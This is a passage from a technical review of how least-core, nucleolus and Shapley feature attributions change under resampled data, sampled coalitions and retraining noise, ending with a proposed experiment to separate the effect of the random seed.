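Few experiments have recomputed core attributions under changed conditions, and most of those varied the data or the sample of coalitions. One refitted a linear model to resampled data, and several solved the least core from only some of the coalitions. Another added training noise, but its players were training examples rather than features. None measured how retraining a model on the same data with a new random seed changes the least-core or nucleolus credits of its features.

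### Refitting the phone-price model to resampled data

Delbianco and Tohmé refitted their phone-price model to 50 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement and leaving out about 37% of the phones. For each feature, they calculated the absolute credit as a share of the total and measured the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile across the refits. Averaged over the seven features, this range was 0.050 for the nucleolus and 0.054 for mean absolute SHAP values. The nucleolus rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the original ranking. Without ties, that would mean about one of the 21 feature pairs was reversed.

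The difference between 0.050 and 0.054 is too small to favour either method. It also isn't evidence that the nucleolus is more stable than the Shapley value, because the two are equal in the variance game of any linear model. The test therefore compares the Shapley value of that game with averaged absolute SHAP values.

On average, 74% of the refitted nucleolus credits fell inside the original core bands. This figure depends heavily on the bands' widths. The three main features have bands between 0.21 and 0.33 wide, but RAM and screen size have bands of zero width, so any credit a refit gives those two falls outside. If the three wide bands contained all their refitted credits, the other four bands contained about 55% of theirs.

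The original bands have an average width of 0.124, about two and a half times the average spread across refits. For this model, choosing a different attribution from the core of one fit can therefore move more credit than resampling the phones does. (The comparison is rough, since the spread covers only the middle 90% of refits.)

The core was non-empty in only 42% of the refits. In the others, the penalty sometimes left RAM or screen size in the model with a tiny coefficient of the wrong sign, which created small negative interactions. The median shortfall ε* was 0.0008 of the variance, and the highest was 0.014. These shortfalls are small, and Delbianco and Tohmé conclude that convexity is robust in practice. But every convex game has a non-empty core, so exact convexity failed in at least 58% of the refits.

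This test varied the data and used only one model, LASSO, which is linear in its features. With the data and penalty fixed, LASSO has a single solution here, so a new random seed could change the game only if it changed the cross-validation folds. We can learn little from this test about boosted trees or neural networks, where training itself is a source of variation.

### What a sample of coalitions guarantees

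A different group of tests keeps the game fixed and varies which coalitions enter the calculation. Yan and Procaccia draw coalitions at random and solve the least-core program with only those constraints. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the resulting attribution under-credits at most a share δ of all coalitions by more than the true ε*, provided the number of sampled coalitions is of order

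(n + log(1/Δ)) / δ².

The required number of sampled coalitions grows in proportion to n, although the total number of coalitions grows as 2ⁿ. If coalitions may fall short by a further ε, the required number grows only with log n, but it also grows with the square of the ratio between the highest and lowest worths of non-empty coalitions. This second bound is useful when the worths are accuracies, but not when some feature is worth nothing alone, because the ratio is then infinite.

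The counting argument from the previous section gives a simpler version when applied to coalitions instead of models. After m draws, the chance that one more random coalition falls short by more than the program's ε is at most n/(m + 1), which is 0.75% for 15 features and 2,000 coalitions. The program's ε can't exceed the true ε*.

These guarantees limit how many coalitions fall short. They don't limit how far the remaining ones fall short, or how far the attribution is from the true least core. The six-feature game shows how much this matters. Its 62 proper coalitions include just one that earns the bonus of 60, the coalition of all four useful features. Without that coalition, the game is additive, and the program has only one solution:

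| | All 62 coalitions (nucleolus) | 61 coalitions, without the useful four |
|---|---|---|
| Useful features | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | 6, 8, 12, 14 |
| Each harmful feature | −10 | 5 |
| ε found by the program | 30 | 0 |
| Largest excess in the full game | 30 | 60 |

The second attribution meets the true least-core constraints for 98% of coalitions, but it gives positive credit to both harmful features. A random sample of half the coalitions misses the crucial coalition 50% of the time, and a random sample of six coalitions misses it 90% of the time.

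### Harmful features become harder to find

Kera and colleagues measured this loss in their larger bonus games. They drew five samples per game and gave every method the same sampled coalitions. Here are the average-precision scores for the set of 60 games with equal numbers of useful and harmful features:

| Method | Useful: all | Useful: 50% | Useful: 10% | Harmful: all | Harmful: 50% | Harmful: 10% |
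|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.000 | 0.845 | 0.787 | 0.673 | 0.654 | 0.609 |
| Solver's corner | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.959 | 0.761 | 0.823 | 0.861 |
| Minimum-norm | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.891 |
| Entropic | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.878 |

Under the minimum-norm and entropic rules, useful features remain easy to find with a tenth of the coalitions, but harmful features become noticeably harder to find. Ranking the useful features is harder than finding them. Under the entropic rule, the share of pairs of useful features ranked in the right order fell from 100% to 85% with half the coalitions and to 61% with a tenth. With the corner that the solver returns, harmful features became easier to find when there were fewer constraints, which is another sign of how arbitrary that corner is.

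The Shapley column probably overstates how much sampling harms the Shapley value in general. A uniform sample contains few very small or very large coalitions, but the Shapley formula gives each of these far more weight than a medium-sized one. Kera and colleagues caution that their comparison concerns this particular estimator.

Harmful features are harder to find because their harm is visible only in coalitions that would otherwise earn the full bonus, and a sample can miss those coalitions. In a separate speed test with 14 useful and two harmful features, only one of the 65,534 proper coalitions earned the bonus. The minimum-norm rule's score for finding the harmful features was 1.000 when it used all the coalitions, 0.819 with half of them and 0.096 with a tenth.

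The lowest possible score in this game is 0.096, which occurs when the two harmful features rank as the most valuable. Each adds 1.4 to ordinary coalitions, compared with about 1 for a useful feature, so they rank highest when the crucial coalition is missing from the sample. The test used five games, and the average score would be 0.819 if four of the half-samples contained that coalition and scored 1, and the fifth scored 0.096. The thousands of other coalitions in the sample apparently made almost no difference to the score.

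These scores are averages over samples. Kera and colleagues do not report how much the attributions differed between samples of the same game, which anyone using sampled coalitions to compare two models would need to know.

In their earlier test, the entropic method reached the same answer to about 10⁻¹² from five starting points. The starting point is therefore not a source of variation for this method. But the test used all the coalitions of games with six to eight features, and it did not vary the coalitions or the model.

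### Searching for the missing coalitions

One can also solve the program with a few coalitions, search for one that the solution under-credits, add it, and repeat, instead of using one large random sample. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* tests this method on documents that a language model uses to answer a question. A set of documents is worth 1 if it gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. When the search drew coalitions at random, the method reached about the same shortfall on held-out coalitions as plain sampling, with 3 to 17 times fewer model calls.

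The credits depended heavily on how the search chose coalitions. Plain sampling gave credit to about 77% of the documents, including 72% of the irrelevant ones. When a language model proposed the coalitions, only 12% to 25% of documents received credit, and at most 2% of the irrelevant ones did, but up to 47% of the documents that contained the full answer received none. The minimum-norm selector roughly doubled the share of documents with credit under the search methods, while the largest excess changed little. A similar largest excess is therefore weak evidence that two attributions agree.

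### The nucleolus needs many more coalitions

Yan and Procaccia also prove a negative result for the nucleolus. They call an attribution approximately right if most coalitions have nearly the same excess as under the true nucleolus. This is stricter than the least-core test, because a coalition fails if its excess is too low as well as too high. Suppose worths lie between 0 and 1, the tolerance on the excess is below 1/50, and the share of coalitions allowed to fail is below 1/200. Then any deterministic method that works for every game with n features needs at least on the order of 2^(n/3) sampled coalitions.

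The same contrast appeared in experiments on three datasets with 10 to 14 features. A small fraction of the coalitions was enough to find an attribution that met nearly all the least-core constraints. For the nucleolus, with a tolerance of 0.01, most coalitions failed the test even when the sample was a sizeable fraction of the total.

The theorem covers the worst possible game and a method that uses only random coalitions, so better results are possible on games with a simple structure. For example, Delbianco and Tohmé fitted surrogates with three-feature interactions to a sample of coalitions, and these came close to the retail model's nucleolus.

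### Noisy training, with training examples as the players

The closest evidence on random seeds comes from data valuation, where the players are training examples and the worth of a set is the accuracy of a model trained on it. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) trained a small image network five times, with different seeds, on each of many subsets of 2,000 pictures, and computed five sets of values. The average rank correlation between seeds was 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value, which averages a player's marginal contributions with equal weight on every coalition.

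Part of that gap comes from the estimators. With 50,000 subsets for 2,000 pictures, the Shapley estimate for each picture averages only about 25 marginal contributions, while the Banzhaf estimate for each picture uses all 50,000 accuracies. Wang and Jia acknowledge that the results depend on the estimators as well as the definitions.

In an appendix, Wang and Jia add the least core to a second test, on two datasets with 200 and 500 training examples. The networks' initial weights and the order of the data varied between training runs. They trained on each sampled subset k times, averaged the accuracies, and compared the resulting ranking of examples with the ranking from k = 50. The Banzhaf ranking was more stable than those from the least core and the other methods on both datasets. The paper plots the least core's result as a curve but gives no numbers for it in the text. Its theory of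 robustness to noise doesn't cover the least core, because the theory applies only to weighted averages of marginal contributions.

The least-core calculation had 500 players and used 2,000 sampled coalitions. At that sample size, the n/(m + 1) bound allows up to 25% of coalitions to fall short by more than the program's ε, even without training noise. Some of the instability may therefore come from sampling too few coalitions.

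The noise also differs. In data valuation, every subset gets its own training run, so the errors in different subsets' worths are largely independent, whereas retraining a single network with a new seed changes the worths of all its feature subsets together. The data-valuation result is therefore more relevant to the refitted feature game, in which every subset of features also gets its own model.

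Independent noise in the worths biases ε* upward, because ε* is the largest of several bounds, one for each minimal balanced collection. In an additive game with three features, all five bounds are 0. With noisy worths, ε* becomes the largest of five errors, which is positive on average even if each error averages 0. Noise can therefore make a core look empty when it is not. Averaging the worths over repeated training runs before computing ε* reduces this bias, but computing ε* for each run and then averaging does not.

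*In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* shows that a few wrong worths can change ε* substantially. In its example, a coalition is worth 1 only if it contains the entire first half of the players, but a faulty estimate also assigns 1 to coalitions that contain the entire second half. With 20 players, the true and estimated games differ on only about 0.1% of coalitions, yet ε* rises from 0 to 1/2. The paper proves that the change in ε* is at most the average error under the worst balanced weighting of coalitions, so an error matters most on coalitions that can have a large weight. In its experiments, one mistaken answer from the language model could produce an apparent shortfall of 1, so the paper reports the 99th percentile of the shortfalls instead of the maximum.

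### A test that would separate the seed from everything else

A direct test would train many models on the same rows, with the same split and hyperparameters and different seeds. It would then make three separate comparisons:

| Effect | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | The trained model | Value function, all coalitions, selector |
| Estimator | Sample of coalitions, solver's starting point | Trained model, value function, selector |
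| Selector | Rule for picking from the least core | Trained model, value function, all coalitions |

The six-feature game shows why the effects of coalition sampling and the training seed need to be separated. The nucleolus assigns each harmful feature −10 when all coalitions are included and 5 when one is missing. A researcher who drew new coalitions for every retrained model could mistake that change for an effect of the seed.

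With about 15 features, the seed comparison does not require sampling coalitions. At the speed Delbianco and Tohmé reported for their retail model, evaluating every coalition and computing the nucleolus and bands for 100 trained models would take about two hours, plus training time.

The estimator comparison would then draw several samples of coalitions for each model. The variance of a feature's credit x splits into two parts,

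Var(x) = Var( E[x | seed] ) + E( Var[x | seed] ),

where the first part is the variation between models and the second is the variation between samples for the same model. Because the exact answers are known, the researcher could also check whether sampling shifts the average credit, which this formula would miss.

For each pair of models, the test should report the largest change in any coalition's worth alongside the change in credits. A Shapley credit can change by at most twice that change in worth, so a larger change in a nucleolus credit would show that the core calculation had amplified a small difference between the games. The test should also record the largest excess that one model's attribution has in the other model's game, because an attribution can change a lot and still be in the core of both games, or change slightly and fall outside the core. If the models' totals differ,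 both measurements should use shares of the total.

Several controls would guard against false conclusions. Training twice with the same seed should give the same game, apart from small numerical differences. The model must also use its seed, since boosted trees without row or column sampling would pass the test only because every seed produces the same model. Adding a near-copy of an important feature would show whether the test can detect instability. Repeating the analysis with a conditional value function would show how much of that instability comes from inputs outside the data.
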